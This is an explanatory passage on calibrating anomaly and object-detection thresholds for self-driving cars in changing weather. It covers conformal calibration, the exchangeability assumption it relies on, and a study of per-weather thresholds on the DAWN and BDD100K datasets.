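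FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, which testers derive from the anomalous scores in the test itself, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for reinforcement learning, explains. In the example, this threshold moves from 1.355 to 2.355 when rain raises the scores. A car can't set its own threshold this way, because it would need labelled anomalies from the current downpour. The road-obstacle benchmark by Chan and colleagues has a similar limitation. By default, it turns scores into outlines of objects using the threshold with the best F1, which a tester can find only with the correct labels.

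Pooling dry and rainy images doesn't help much. If there are equal numbers of each and scores are one unit higher in the rain, AUROC in this example falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, because most anomalies still score above most normal images.

Real scores also drift, though less neatly. In the simulator tests described earlier, SelfOracle's thresholds worked as intended in normal conditions but gave too many false alarms in unfamiliar ones.

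In principle, developers can correct a uniform shift in scores by moving the threshold by the same amount, but this doesn't correct a loss of separation between normal and anomalous scores. For example, if rain raises normal scores by one unit and leaves anomaly scores unchanged, a threshold of 2.645 restores the 5% false alarm rate but misses 36% of the anomalies.

### Conformal calibration and its main assumption

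Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate, and it doesn't need to assume a particular curve for the scores. Cai and Koutsoukos used a form of it in their monitors. Developers score n normal images that the detector didn't train on, choose an acceptable false alarm rate α, and use the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. With 99 images and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new normal image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It beats the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

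The argument requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the probability of any set of scores. Random draws from the same mix of roads and weather meet this condition. If all 99 calibration images are dry and the new one is wet, the new image's score isn't equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the guarantee no longer applies. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a similar problem in inspection robots, where changes in the surroundings or ageing hardware can make old thresholds misleading.

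Adding rain to the calibration set controls the false alarm rate only on average. Suppose 10% of driving is in rain that raises scores by one unit, as in the example above. A threshold of about 1.84 gives a false alarm rate of 5% overall, but 3% in dry weather and 20% in rain. The 20% rate makes the alarm close to useless in rain, even though the overall guarantee holds.

The false alarm rate per decision also has to suit how often the detector makes a decision. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets this rate, α, to 0.001 for industrial sensors read every 10 seconds, which means about one false alarm every three hours. At the same setting, a camera detector that makes ten decisions a second would average one every 100 seconds, though they would tend to come in bursts because neighbouring frames are similar.

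Researchers have extended conformal methods to data that aren't exchangeable. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) lists several results, including proofs that ordinary conformal thresholds still provide a weaker guarantee in many such cases. It also mentions adaptive conformal inference, which continually adjusts the threshold based on recent errors. A false alarm raises the threshold, and a normal input that triggers no alarm lowers it slightly.

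A car cannot easily determine which of its alarms were false. Without that information, a program could raise the threshold whenever alarms become frequent. This would reduce alarms in rain, but if a lorry had scattered its load over 500 m of road, the program would also raise the threshold until the debris counted as normal.

### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

If data from rain and dry roads aren't exchangeable, developers can calibrate on each separately. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a November 2026 study by Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, tests this with YOLOv8x, which detects ordinary objects such as cars and people rather than anomalies. Unlike an anomaly score, its score rises with confidence that a familiar object is present. The program keeps a detection if its confidence is at least τ, so a lower τ means fewer missed objects but more false detections.

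The study limits missed objects instead of false alarms. For each calibration image, the researchers calculate the share of real objects that have no matching detection at threshold τ. R(τ) is the average of these shares over the n calibration images for one kind of weather. They choose the highest τ that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

This keeps the expected share of missed objects in a new image at or below α, provided the image is exchangeable with the calibration images for that weather. The extra term 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin for small samples. With α = 0.2, the average miss rate in calibration can be at most 19.4% with 128 images and at most 12% with ten.

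The researchers set α to 0.2 and used real images from BDD100K and DAWN, which has fog, rain, snow and sand. They randomly split the DAWN images into calibration and test halves 200 times.

| Test images | Calibration images | Objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All weather together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
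| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Same conditions | Within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

With the common threshold, the share of objects missed in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of the splits. Separate calibration fixed this, but at night it led to 117 false objects in a single image, which is more than a car can react to. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of false objects. A 20% limit on missed objects is also lax for a car, since it allows one object in five to go unnoticed. A much stricter limit would be impossible with this detector, because it produced no usable detection for 11–18% of objects at any threshold.

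Separate thresholds also don't make the detector better at telling objects from background. The researchers assigned a penalty to each miss and each false detection and compared the totals. The total penalty with separate thresholds was between 2% lower and 3% higher than with one common threshold. Separate thresholds are useful for meeting a set limit on misses in each kind of weather, but they lead to more false detections.

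The method depends on identifying the weather correctly, but the researchers' camera-based weather-recognition programs did not reliably detect fog. If they classify fog as clear air, the car applies the wrong threshold when the correction matters. Fog also varies in density, so with a threshold that meets the limit on average across all the foggy images, the detector may still miss far more than 20% of objects in the densest fog.

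Taylor and colleagues therefore propose an alternative that needs no weather label. A second model estimates the probability p that each detection is real, and the program keeps the detection if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

where λ is the number of false detections the developers would accept to avoid one miss. If λ is 10, the program keeps everything with a probability of at least 9.1%. But fog distorts these probabilities too. Among detections in DAWN's foggy images with an estimated probability near 9.1%, 17% were real, so the program discards some detections that the developers would want to keep. The researchers plan to add a guarantee on misses for each condition, which would bring back the need to identify the weather.

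Applying the same bound to an anomaly detector would be harder still, because it requires labelled anomalies in every kind of weather. ComsAmy, the set of real photographs described earlier, has an average of 36 for each adverse condition. If developers used half of them for calibration, the safety margin alone would be 1/19, or 5.3%, so they couldn't guarantee a miss rate of 5% even if the detector found every anomaly. A limit on false alarms is much easier to calibrate, since it needs only ordinary images from each kind of weather, and any drive in the rain supplies thousands. It would stop the alarm from sounding throughout a shower, but it wouldn't guarantee that the detector still finds the box.
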